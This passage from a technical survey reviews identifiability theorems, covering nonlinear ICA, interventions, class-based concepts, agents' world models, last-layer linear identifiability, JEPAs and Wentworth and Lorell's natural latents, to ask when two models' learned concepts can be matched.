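The extra data can be a second view of the same latents, such as a sound recording that accompanies a video. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* that two different nonlinear mixtures can be enough to recover independent latents. The second view must contain a noisy version of each latent, with separate noise for each. The two views must also differ enough, a condition on how the distribution of each noisy version varies with the value of the original latent. The second view then acts as an auxiliary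 variable for the first.

Stronger results use interventions. An *intervention* changes the mechanism that sets one latent and leaves the other mechanisms alone. It is *perfect* if the latent no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, an experimenter performs a perfect intervention on a patient's hydration by setting it with a drip, regardless of whether the patient has an infection.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the mixing function and the causal relations are linear. It proves that one perfect intervention on each latent, plus data from the undisturbed system, is enough to recover the latents up to order and scale. If any latent lacks an intervention, different models can fit all the data. The proof compares tables of correlations before and after each intervention. Changing one mechanism alters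 only one component of the table, which shows the direction in which the latent affects the observables.

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allowed any smooth, invertible mixing function and any smooth causal relations. For two latents, they proved that undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per latent are enough to recover each latent up to order and stretching, provided the distributions are not finely tuned to hide the difference. For more latents, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each to get the same result. The learner need not know which latent an intervention affects, but must know which two data sets share a target.

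Pairs of interventions help because comparing them can isolate a single latent. Suppose two data sets come from different perfect interventions on hydration. Dividing one density by the other cancels the mixing function and the mechanisms for all the other latents, so the ratio depends on hydration alone. If Bob's model also treats the two data sets as interventions on a single latent, the same ratio depends only on that latent in his model, which must therefore correspond to hydration. With one intervention and undisturbed data, the ratio also depends on whatever normally causes hydration, and the match is harder to establish.

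Restricting the causal relations again reduces the number of interventions required. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) showed that one perfect intervention per latent is enough under general mixing if the relations between the latents are linear with Gaussian noise.

Intervening on every latent is rarely possible, so researchers have also looked for guarantees that need only a few naturally occurring data sets, or *environments*. Montagna and Locatello (2026) proved in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that a base environment and two others are enough, no matter how many variables there are. In their setting, the causal variables are observed, and the latents are the separate random influences on each one. The causal relations must have no loops or hidden common causes, and they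 must stay the same while the distributions of all the random influences change.

The Darmois construction produces rival accounts of height and weight, with Alice starting from height and Bob from weight. In the original population, the average height at a given weight rises by 0.50 cm for each kilogram. In a second population, where the spread of heights is twice as large but Alice's rule for weight is unchanged, it rises by 0.85 cm. Alice can account for this by changing only the distribution of her first latent and keeping her mixing function, whereas Bob has to change his mixing function or give up the independence of his latents.

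In Montagna and Locatello's simulations, their method's error in inferring the causal order was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with 20, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). Methods that used only one environment did no better than guessing. But the theorem can't be used to recover the objects in an image from its pixels, because every latent in it belongs to a variable that someone has already measured.

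The table compares how much data each result requires for ten latents.

| Result | Main restriction | Data for ten latents |
|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and Morioka | Latents independent in each segment, with one varying statistic | 11 segments |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Latents independent in each setting, with Gaussian means and variances varying | 21 settings |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear mixing and linear causal relations | Undisturbed data and 10 interventions |
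| Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues | Linear causal relations with Gaussian noise | Undisturbed data and 10 interventions |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Perfect interventions in known pairs | 20 interventions |
| Montagna and Locatello | Causal variables observed, no loops | 3 environments |

The intervention theorems apply to two minds only if both model the same change as an intervention on a single latent variable, which requires them to divide the world at the same level of detail. A doctor may think of an antibiotic as acting on one variable, the infection. If a network instead tracks 50 separate immune processes, the same drug changes many of its latent variables at once, and the theorems do not apply.

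### Concepts from differences between classes

People often learn concepts by comparing kinds of things. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves an identifiability theorem based on this idea. The auxiliary variable is a set of class labels, such as "shark" and "turtle", each of which affects only some of the latents. The theorem makes no assumption about the form of the distributions and, unlike many earlier results, does not require 2n + 1 classes.

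The guarantee begins with comparing pairs of classes. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the shark label affects the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the turtle label affects "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two separates the concepts found only in sharks from those that turtles have. Separating "predator" from "sleek body", which both belong to sharks alone, would take another class with only one of them.

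A component-wise match for every concept that depends on class requires a condition called *structural diversity*. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the other classes together have all the remaining concepts. Suppose one class has concepts 1 and 3, another has 2 and 3, and a third has 1 and 2. Comparing the first two classes isolates concept 1, because only the first has it and the second has both 2 and 3. The other concepts can be isolated in the same way. Concepts that do not depend on class, such as lighting, are recovered only as a block unless further conditions hold.

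The proof again starts from two models that make the same predictions for every class. It also requires the second model to have no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. Mixing concept 1 with another concept would add a link to some class that lacks concept 1, so the sparsest model keeps them separate. The concepts must also be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues argue that this assumption is natural, because wings and feathers go together across animals but need not vary together among birds.

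In tests on images of clothes, the method found latents that appeared to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. The researchers judged this by looking at how the pictures changed. In photographs of faces, some concepts remained entangled. The theorem predicts such failures when classes overlap too much. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds all defined by features like "barks" and "furry".

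This route comes closest to how two people align their vocabularies, by pointing to the same examples and using the same names for them. Two minds would have to share the class labels and agree on what members of each class look like. Both would also need the sparsest possible links between classes and concepts, which good prediction does not ensure.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a limit on all these methods in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about the insides of language models. A method can separate two variables only if they vary separately in the data. If a text's sentiment always changes with its topic, a method may recover their combination but not sentiment alone. Two minds could make the same predictions about such texts even if one has a single combined concept and the other has separate concepts of sentiment and topic.

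### What competent agents must encode

All the theorems so far start from matching predictions. Another group of results starts from competence, and the goal is to show that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned certain facts about its environment. If two agents had to learn the same facts, those facts might give them something to translate.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered an agent whose reward depends on its decision and on the environment. The decision does not affect the environment. The agent must perform well after many possible shifts, each an intervention on the environment's variables or a random mixture of such interventions. It is told which shift has occurred and then chooses a policy.

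They proved that, for almost all environments of this kind, the optimal policies across all the shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that affects the reward. If the agent performs slightly below optimal, its policies still determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. The result requires the optimal decision to differ between at least some distributions, since otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.

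The proof works by inferring probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent gets a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has an infection, and an experimenter varies the fraction of cases, 1 − q, in which the patient is cured beforehand. If the agent stops guessing "infection" when q falls below 0.625, it must be treating the original chance of infection as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter can repeat this with the patient's hydration set at different levels. If the switching point moves, hydration affects infection.

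Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n stages with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, which is the chance that an action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

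√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of one half, this gives a maximum error of 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. To extract the estimate, one offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as having an action succeed at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The k at which its preference switches shows roughly how often it expects success. Agents that are only good at achieving goals in a single step need not encode transition probabilities.

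In both theorems, an agent "encodes" a causal model if someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. This is weaker than holding the model as a usable concept. An enormous table that lists the right action for every shift or goal would satisfy the conditions of the theorems, and the same procedure could extract a causal model from it, but no entry in the table stands for infection or hydration. The same is true of an agent that encrypts its inputs and works on the encrypted data.

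The table is an unrealistic agent, partly because of its size. A network that handles vastly more situations than it has parameters must compute its answers, and it could plausibly do so by reusing an internal model of the environment. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about compactness that neither theorem makes. Even with that assumption, the network's variables might be any invertible scrambling of those in the extracted model.

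Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction for evidence from inside a network. If a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there or use it. Changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes gives stronger evidence, though the mechanism found may not be the only one and the effect may not carry over to new inputs. The Richens theorems concern only behaviour, so they provide neither kind of evidence.

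The theorems also take the variables as given. The first defines the shifts as interventions on particular variables, and the second assumes the states are fully observed. Two agents that satisfy the conditions for the same environment must approximately agree on how those variables behave, but this does not establish that the agents have the same latents underlying those variables.

The theorems do give a reason to expect stronger agreement in predictions. The intervention theorems for latents assume that two minds agree about what happens under many interventions. Richens and Everitt show that two agents robust to the same shifts would have to agree about this for the variables that affect their rewards. If those variables were the observables, and each intervention acted on a single latent in both minds, von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem could match the latents. Competence supports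 the claim that the two minds agree about interventions, but the claim that both have latents that can be intervened on one at a time would need separate evidence.

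## What common training objectives fix in a model's representation

Language models learn from ordinary text, without interventions or labelled settings. A language model takes a context, such as the start of a sentence, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its internal representation is a function of the context rather than a hidden cause of the text. We can still ask whether two models that make the same predictions must have the same representation, and for the last layer, a few lines of algebra are enough to answer this.

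### The last layer

The last layer turns a context x into a list of M numbers, the *embedding* f(x). The model also stores a list of M numbers for each token y, the *unembedding* g(y). It scores a token by the inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

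summing over every token y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their embeddings. The result covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers.

The theorem assumes a *diversity condition*, which requires M pairs of tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 entries in its embedding.

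For the proof, suppose that Alice's model (f, g) and Bob's model (f′, g′) give the same probabilities. For any tokens a and b, the ratio P(a | x)/P(b | x) is then the same in both models. The denominators cancel in this ratio, so taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Each of the M pairs gives one such equation. The differences in unembeddings form the rows of two matrices, D for Alice and D′ for Bob, so D f(x) = D′ f′(x) for every context x. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so f(x) = D⁻¹D′ f′(x). The matrix D⁻¹D′ is the same for every context, so it is the linear map.

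In the proof, the entries of D f(x) are log odds between pairs of tokens, so the embedding is a linear recoding of the model's predictions. Suppose the hospital network ends in a layer of this kind and predicts recovery, no change or deterioration from a two-number embedding. Two patients with the same forecast must have the same embedding, even if one has an infection and the other is dehydrated. If the network distinguishes the two causes, it must do so in an earlier layer.

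A doctor who made exactly the same forecasts could calculate the network's embedding from those odds alone. This would translate the network's forecasts, but not its reasons for them. A language model's last layer is more informative, because the odds on 50,000 tokens also reflect things like topic, grammar and tone. Even so, the match holds only up to a linear transformation, so individual components may not correspond.

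### Embeddings of different sizes

Different developers choose embeddings of different sizes, and a model may not use every dimension it has. Suppose Bob adds a third number to a two-number embedding, and the third number in every token's unembedding is 5. The new number then adds the same amount to every token's score, whatever its value, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Bob could use it to store the length of the context or a random code, which Alice could not recover from her two numbers.

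*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is the only additional way the models can differ. It separates the part of each embedding that affects the probabilities from the part that does not, and calls the number of dimensions in the first part the model's *effective complexity*. Two models that make the same predictions have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map relates the parts of their embeddings that affect the probabilities. The remaining parts can differ in any way. The theorem holds without the diversity condition and for embeddings of different sizes, but both models must use the same tokens.

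The theorem helps explain why researchers find similar linear patterns in many language models. For example, when the question "Is the text written in English?" is added to the end of a text, the part of the new embedding that determines the answer may be a fixed linear function of the original text's embedding, plus a constant. Marconato and colleagues proved that if one model has such a property, so does every model with the same predictions, provided that the property involves only the parts of the embeddings that affect the predictions. Finding the pattern in a second model with the same predictions is therefore no further evidence of shared concepts.

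Some observed patterns go beyond what the theorem guarantees. In many language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is nearly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Models that make equal predictions must share this pattern only in the part of the unembedding that affects predictions. Large differences in the rest of the unembedding would hide the pattern from the usual methods of plotting representations, but researchers still see it, so that remaining part is probably small in practice. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the training method or architecture may favour such solutions.

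### Nearly equal predictions

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when their embeddings are far from linearly related.

Their construction starts with a model whose unembeddings all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its most likely label. To make a second model, they shuffle the unembeddings among the labels and move each input's embedding along with its label, keeping its length and its angle to the label's unembedding. In an example with four labels and two dimensions, every embedding has length 1 and points in exactly the same direction as its label's unembedding.

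| Label | Direction in Alice's model | Direction in Bob's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" a score of ρ, the label opposite "cat" a score of −ρ, and the other two labels a score of 0. The scores differ only because the opposite label is "truck" in Alice's model and "dog" in Bob's. When ρ is 3, both models give the correct label a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.19 bits. When ρ is 18, the divergence is about 0.0000004 bits. Each model's embeddings stay the same as ρ changes. No linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's, because "cat" and "truck" are opposites in Alice's model but at right angles in Bob's, and a linear map sends opposites to opposites.

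Nielsen and colleagues simulated their construction with the same range of lengths. The KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 for linearly related representations and 0 for unrelated ones.

The linear map depends on log odds, which give ratios between negligible probabilities as much weight as any others. When ρ is 18 and the picture shows a cat, Alice's model assigns "dog" a probability of about 1 in 66 million, and Bob's assigns it about 1 in 4 quadrillion. This disagreement adds very little to the KL divergence, which weights each disagreement by how often the event happens. Mixing distributions in tiny proportions causes a related problem for natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell's formal account of shared concepts.

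The standard training loss also depends on the probability the model assigns to what actually happens, so it can't rule out such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss even when their embeddings are not linearly related.

They also found shuffled representations in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers had two-dimensional embeddings in which each class formed a cluster. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their canonical correlation was only 0.55.

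This is evidence that equally good models can have different representations, but it doesn't test the theorem about nearly equal predictions, because the two classifiers' predictions were quite different (the KL divergence between them was about 1.13). A two-dimensional embedding also forces the ten classes into a ring, where each has only two neighbours. With more dimensions, a class can be next to many others, so models may be less likely to arrange the classes differently.

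A different measure of closeness between predictions does guarantee similar representations. When two models' predictions differ, the earlier proof gives f(x) = A f′(x) + e(x), where A is a matrix and the error e(x) depends only on differences between the models' log odds. An error that is the same for every input only shifts the whole embedding, so Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the differences between the models' log probabilities vary across inputs and across labels, after adjusting for scale. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε, where 0 means that they match up to a linear map.

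The bound is useful only if ε is less than 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for 1,000. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55. Measuring this distance also requires accurate log probabilities for very unlikely outcomes. A network can compute these, but no doctor could say whether an outcome's probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

Larger networks may come closer to meeting the condition. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by direction, using 20 random seeds for each of five widths from 16 to 256. Among the networks that reached 90% accuracy, wider ones had a smaller average distance between their predictions, less variation in that distance, and more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues had earlier found that embeddings came closer to being linearly related with more data and larger networks.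 Neither theorem predicts these trends, so they are evidence about how networks learn rather than about what matching predictions imply.

### Earlier layers

If the hospital network distinguishes infection from dehydration, it probably does so several layers before the forecast. Later layers process this representation nonlinearly, so the argument from log odds does not apply to it. Nelson and colleagues proved a result for such earlier layers by assuming instead that the later layers distort distances only to a limited degree.

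Suppose two training runs produce identical outputs. Applying the first run's later layers and then inverting the second run's later layers maps an intermediate layer of the first run to one of the second. If the later layers of both runs roughly preserve small distances, so does this map. It must then be close to a rigid map (a rotation, a reflection and a shift), as in Buchholz and Schölkopf's theorem on nearly isometric mixing functions.

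If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, a rigid map takes one representation to the other with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The match is exact when L is 0, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the later layers begin to distort distances. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01, and making L a hundred times smaller reduces it only tenfold, to 0.014.

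A rotation still mixes the entries of the representation. Nelson and colleagues proved that linear ICA can remove this rotation, leaving entries that match one to one up to order and sign, with a small error if the original error was small. This gives statistical identifiability. For structural identifiability, they also assume that independent, non-Gaussian latents generated the data through a nearly isometric mixing function, and that the network reconstructs the data perfectly. In one of their examples, a white square slides sideways across a picture. A small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts, so the distance between pictures tracks how far the square moved.

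In tests on small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, limiting the distortion in the decoder made separate runs more alike, as the theory predicts. Nelson and colleagues then compared pairs of larger pretrained models. The table gives the average error left after the best alignment of each kind, as a fraction of the representation's width. A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

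| Pair of models | Reordering only | Linear ICA | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The linear alignment of the language models had an error of 0.131, only 40% lower than the error from reordering alone, although Nelson and colleagues describe the alignment as excellent. The masked autoencoders matched much better. ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement of the best rigid map without using matched examples to find the axes.

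ICA also helped recover known factors in four sets of images. With ICA, an ordinary autoencoder's average score for separating the factors rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. The comparison used labels to choose the best version of each model, so a user without labels may not get these scores.

A more practical test used a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier used the autoencoder's representation to tell whether a particular gene had been altered in plates of cells it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the classifier scored 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 with the standardised one and 0.705 after ICA, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.679 with a random rotation of the standardised representation, so the axes found by ICA were more useful than arbitrary ones, though the gain was small.

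The main difficulty is the assumption about distances, which Nelson and colleagues say is hard to test, although common training techniques seem to push networks towards satisfying it. The assumption also excludes later layers that discard information. If Alice's network tracks the suits of cards but its later layers output only colours, those layers send hearts and diamonds to the same output, so no finite L satisfies the assumption. Bob's network could then give identical outputs while tracking only colours. The hospital network would be similar if it identified the cause of an illness but output only a forecast.

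### Human concepts in next-token prediction

The results so far compare one network with another. Comparing a network with the concepts behind human writing requires a model of how those concepts produce text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models the concepts as yes-or-no latent variables, and each token reveals the values of all of them. A context determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

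Jiang and colleagues proved that if a concept has the same log odds in every context that leaves it open, changing the concept always shifts the unembedding in the same direction, ignoring any part of the space that those contexts do not determine. If gender meets this condition, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Concepts that are independent of each other meet it, but most are not.

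Their second explanation is about training. If a context rules out "queen", a model can fit the data by raising the score for "king" ever further above the score for "queen", and many directions in the representation would achieve this. In a simplified version of the problem with fixed embeddings, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network to reduce its loss) makes the differences for all such word pairs point in the same direction. Training can therefore determine how a model represents near-zero probabilities, even where the differences barely affect KL divergence. In simulations, the linear pattern appeared even when the concepts depended on one another in random ways.

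Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with any number of values and any causal relations, and a token need not reveal them. They assume that a combination of concepts c produces both the context x and the next token y, and that x and y are independent once c is known. Their theorem gives conditions under which the last-layer embedding is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·log P(c | x) + b,

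where log P(c | x) is a list with one entry for each possible combination of concepts, A is a matrix, and b is constant. The embedding would then be a linear function of what a reader who knew the true concepts should believe about them after reading the context.

The proof starts from two expressions for the log probability of each token, one given by the model's score and the other in terms of beliefs about concepts. Subtracting one token's equation from the others and applying the diversity condition gives the formula above plus a leftover term. This term depends on the uncertainty about the concepts that remains when both x and y are known. Liu and colleagues write ε for the probability that the most likely combination of concepts, given x and y, is wrong. The formula is exact when ε is 0.

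For ε close to 0, the theorem adds two conditions on the tokens used in the proof. Taken alone, each of these tokens must imply nearly the same beliefs about the concepts as the others. Given the context, learning which of them came next must also make almost no difference to those beliefs.

The second condition is more restrictive than it seems. By Bayes' rule,

P(c | x, y₁) / P(c | x, y₀) = [P(y₁ | c) / P(y₀ | c)] ÷ [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)].

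If the left side is close to 1 for every combination c and every context x, the odds between y₁ and y₀ must be almost the same in every context. The embedding is a linear recoding of such odds, so for fixed unembeddings it would barely depend on the context. Liu and colleagues informally describe the condition as applying only to combinations relevant to the text. A theorem restricted this way might avoid the problem, but their formula covers all combinations.

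Their measurements don't show that ε is small either. As a rough proxy for ε, they trained classifiers for 27 concepts, scaled the outputs to sum to 1, and subtracted the largest from 1. Only 5% of examples gave a value below about 0.75, while the theorem needs values near 0. They argue that the leftover term is negligible because its estimated size, proportional to |log ε|, is small, but |log ε| is small here because ε is far from 0.

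The theorem also does not establish that the concepts are human ones. Suppose the true concepts are sentiment (positive or negative) and tense (past or present). We could replace sentiment with an odd concept that is true of texts that are either positive and past or negative and present. Both pairs of concepts distinguish the same four kinds of text, so the formula holds equally well for either pair. The link to human concepts comes only from the assumption that they generate text.

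Liu and colleagues isolated each concept using pairs of words or texts that differ only in that concept, such as singular and plural nouns or English and French words. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, a linear classifier for each concept lined up well with the average difference in representation between the members of its pairs, and much less with the differences for other concepts. This held when they used separate examples for the classifiers and the differences. The results are good evidence that these concepts have approximately linear representations. But people chose the concepts in advance, so the experiments do not show how much of the representation lies outside any list of concepts that people would write.

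### Joint-embedding models

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) learns by comparing inputs instead of predicting tokens. It trains on pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene, and learns to give both inputs similar embeddings. Another term in the training objective prevents it from giving every input the same embedding. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves conditions under which such models, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation.

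The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states and that every observation, whether a photograph, a caption or any other kind of data, reveals which state the world is in. All the models must train on pairs that link the same states with the same probabilities, and each must reach the best possible value of its objective. The best embedding of the world's states must also be unique up to rotation.

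Each photograph corresponds to one state, so a function of photographs is also a function of states. The same is true of captions. The two training problems are therefore identical when written in terms of states. If this shared problem has only one solution up to rotation, the two models' solutions can differ only by a rotation.

Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for a standard version of the objective. This version minimises the average squared distance between the embeddings of a pair, and requires the k entries of the embedding to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best solution comes from the k strongest patterns in the network that links paired states, and is unique up to rotation if pattern k is stronger than pattern k + 1.

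Li (2026) pointed out in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that this gap disappears when both members of a pair show the same scene, which is the case Balestriero and LeCun use to motivate the theorem. If every observation reveals the state, any function of the state gives two views of the same state the same embedding. Every function that meets the requirements on mean, variance and correlation is then equally good.

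An example with three equally likely states and one-number embeddings shows how badly agreement can fail. Alice's model learns from photographs of the weather, and Bob's learns from captions.

| State | Alice's embedding | Bob's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Rainy | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| Snowy | 0 | −1.41 |

Both embeddings have mean 0 and variance 1, and both achieve a perfect score on same-state pairs. But they are uncorrelated, and the only available rotation, a change of sign, does not turn one into the other. Alice's embedding can be translated into Bob's by a function, but not the reverse, because Bob's model gives sunny and rainy days the same number.

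The set of best embeddings grows with the number of states in the world. For 60 states and eight-dimensional embeddings, Li calculates that this set has 8 × 59 − 36 = 436 dimensions, of which rotations account for only 28. Even after the rotation that best aligns them, two of these solutions can be as far apart as any two allowed embeddings. But if the embedding has one dimension fewer than the number of states, the solutions differ only by rotation.

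The theorem remains true, because it allows pairs that link different states. If a tenth of the pairs in the weather example joined a sunny day with a rainy one, Alice's embedding would have an average loss of 0.1 × 2.45² = 0.6. Bob's would still have a loss of zero, making it the only solution, apart from its sign. Balestriero and LeCun also bound the disagreement between two models trained on somewhat different links, but that bound again requires a gap. Li's objection therefore refutes the claim that two views of one scene are enough, but not the conditional theorem.

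A model may use part of its embedding for details peculiar to its kind of data, such as the wording of a caption or the camera angle of a photograph. No rotation can match these details to anything in another kind of data. Balestriero and LeCun also prove, without a gap, that the average squared error after the best rotation is at least 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ now stands for the lower of the two models' scores for how far their embeddings depend on the scene alone. With eight dimensions and a ρ of 0.75, the error is at least 4 out of a possible 16. As Li notes, this bound can show that two models disagree but not that they agree. Alice's and Bob's weather embeddings both score 1, so the bound is 0, although their actual error is the largest possible.

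Real captions also violate the assumption that an observation reveals the state, because "a dog on a beach" fits many scenes. This ambiguity can help make the solution unique, because the model must give the same embedding to all the scenes a caption could describe, which indirectly links different states. Li proves that a model trained on same-scene pairs of ambiguous observations has a unique solution up to rotation if these links have a suitable gap. However, photographs and captions are ambiguous about different things, so the two models may have different solutions.

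Balestriero and LeCun report that a small text model trained on caption pairs aligned better with an image model than language models with up to 72 billion parameters did. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that some kinds of pairs produce better alignment than others, but not as evidence for the theorem, whose assumptions they do not meet.

Assuming that a person and a network share pairs would mean assuming that both treat the same pairs of situations as alike, and equally often. A network's standards of similarity come from whoever chooses its training pairs and from any ambiguities in the data.

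## Concepts guaranteed to translate: natural latents and condensation

Most of the theorems so far apply to models that share a form, such as the same kind of last layer or an invertible mixing function. Wentworth and Lorell drop that requirement. In their setup, Alice and Bob both predict the same two observables. How Alice's latent relates to those observables determines whether she can be sure, without knowing how Bob's model works, that her latent is a function of his.

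### Mediation and redundancy

Call the two observables X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if the observables are independent once Λ is known, so that

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

For example, earlier rolls of a die help predict later ones if you don't know the die's bias, but not if you already know it exactly. The bias therefore mediates between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, because people who build models usually want the latents to explain why the observables are correlated.

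A latent satisfies *redundancy* if either observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, and both show its paint, the bicycle's colour is redundant. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

For an exact example, suppose someone picks a suit at random, then draws one card of that suit from each of two packs of playing cards. The two cards are the observables.

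| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the cards | No | Yes |
| Suit of the cards | Yes | Yes |
| The first card | Yes | No |
| Both cards | Yes | No |

The colour does not mediate, because someone who knows only that both cards are red can still learn from the first card whether the second is a heart or a diamond. The suit does mediate, because the ranks are independent. The first card also mediates, but trivially, because someone who already knows it can learn nothing more about it from the second card.

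### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant across them. The mediating latents in the table are the suit, the first card and the pair of cards, and each of them determines both redundant latents, the colour and the suit.

The exact version has a short proof. Let M be Bob's mediator and R be Alice's redundant latent, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

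1. Fix a value m of Bob's latent and a value r of Alice's, and write p for the probability that R = r when M = m.
2. Either observable determines R, so f₁(X₁) equals r with probability p, and so does f₂(X₂). They always agree, so the probability that both equal r is also p.
3. The observables are independent once M is known, so the probability that both equal r is p × p.
4. Therefore p = p², and p is either 0 or 1.

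The same holds for every r, so each value of Bob's latent leaves only one possible value of Alice's, which means her latent is a function of his.

In the card example, if Bob's latent sometimes left the suit undecided, with a 50% chance of hearts, then given that latent each card would be a heart half the time, independently of the other. Bob would then expect one heart and one card of another suit half the time, although such pairs never occur. To predict correctly with a latent that mediates, he has to track the suit in some form.

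The proof can compare latents from two separate models because R is a function of the observables. Bob can define R in his own model by applying f₁ to X₁, even if he has never used the concept. In an earlier version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker kind of redundancy, which requires only that removing any one observable loses no information about the latent. A latent of this kind can contain randomness unrelated to the observables, such as a private coin toss, and Bob could not recover that part. The earlier theorem therefore guarantees only that Bob's latent contains everything Alice's latent reveals about the observables. It also requires that the two latents be related only through the observables.

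An approximate version of the theorem follows from similar reasoning:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the observables given Bob's latent, which is zero if mediation is exact. The other two measure how far Alice's latent is from being redundant. To derive the bound, we start with the uncertainty about R given both M and X₁, which is at most H(R | X₁) bits. The uncertainty given M alone is that amount plus whatever X₁ would add about R. X₁ adds little about X₂ once M is known, because M approximately mediates between them, and it can add little more about R, because R is nearly a function of X₂. If the mediation error is ε and each redundancy error is at most δ, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε + 2δ bits.

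### Why the guarantee needs redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. Bob might use X₁ itself, since an observable always mediates between itself and anything else, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He might also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. Since it also mediates by assumption, it is natural.

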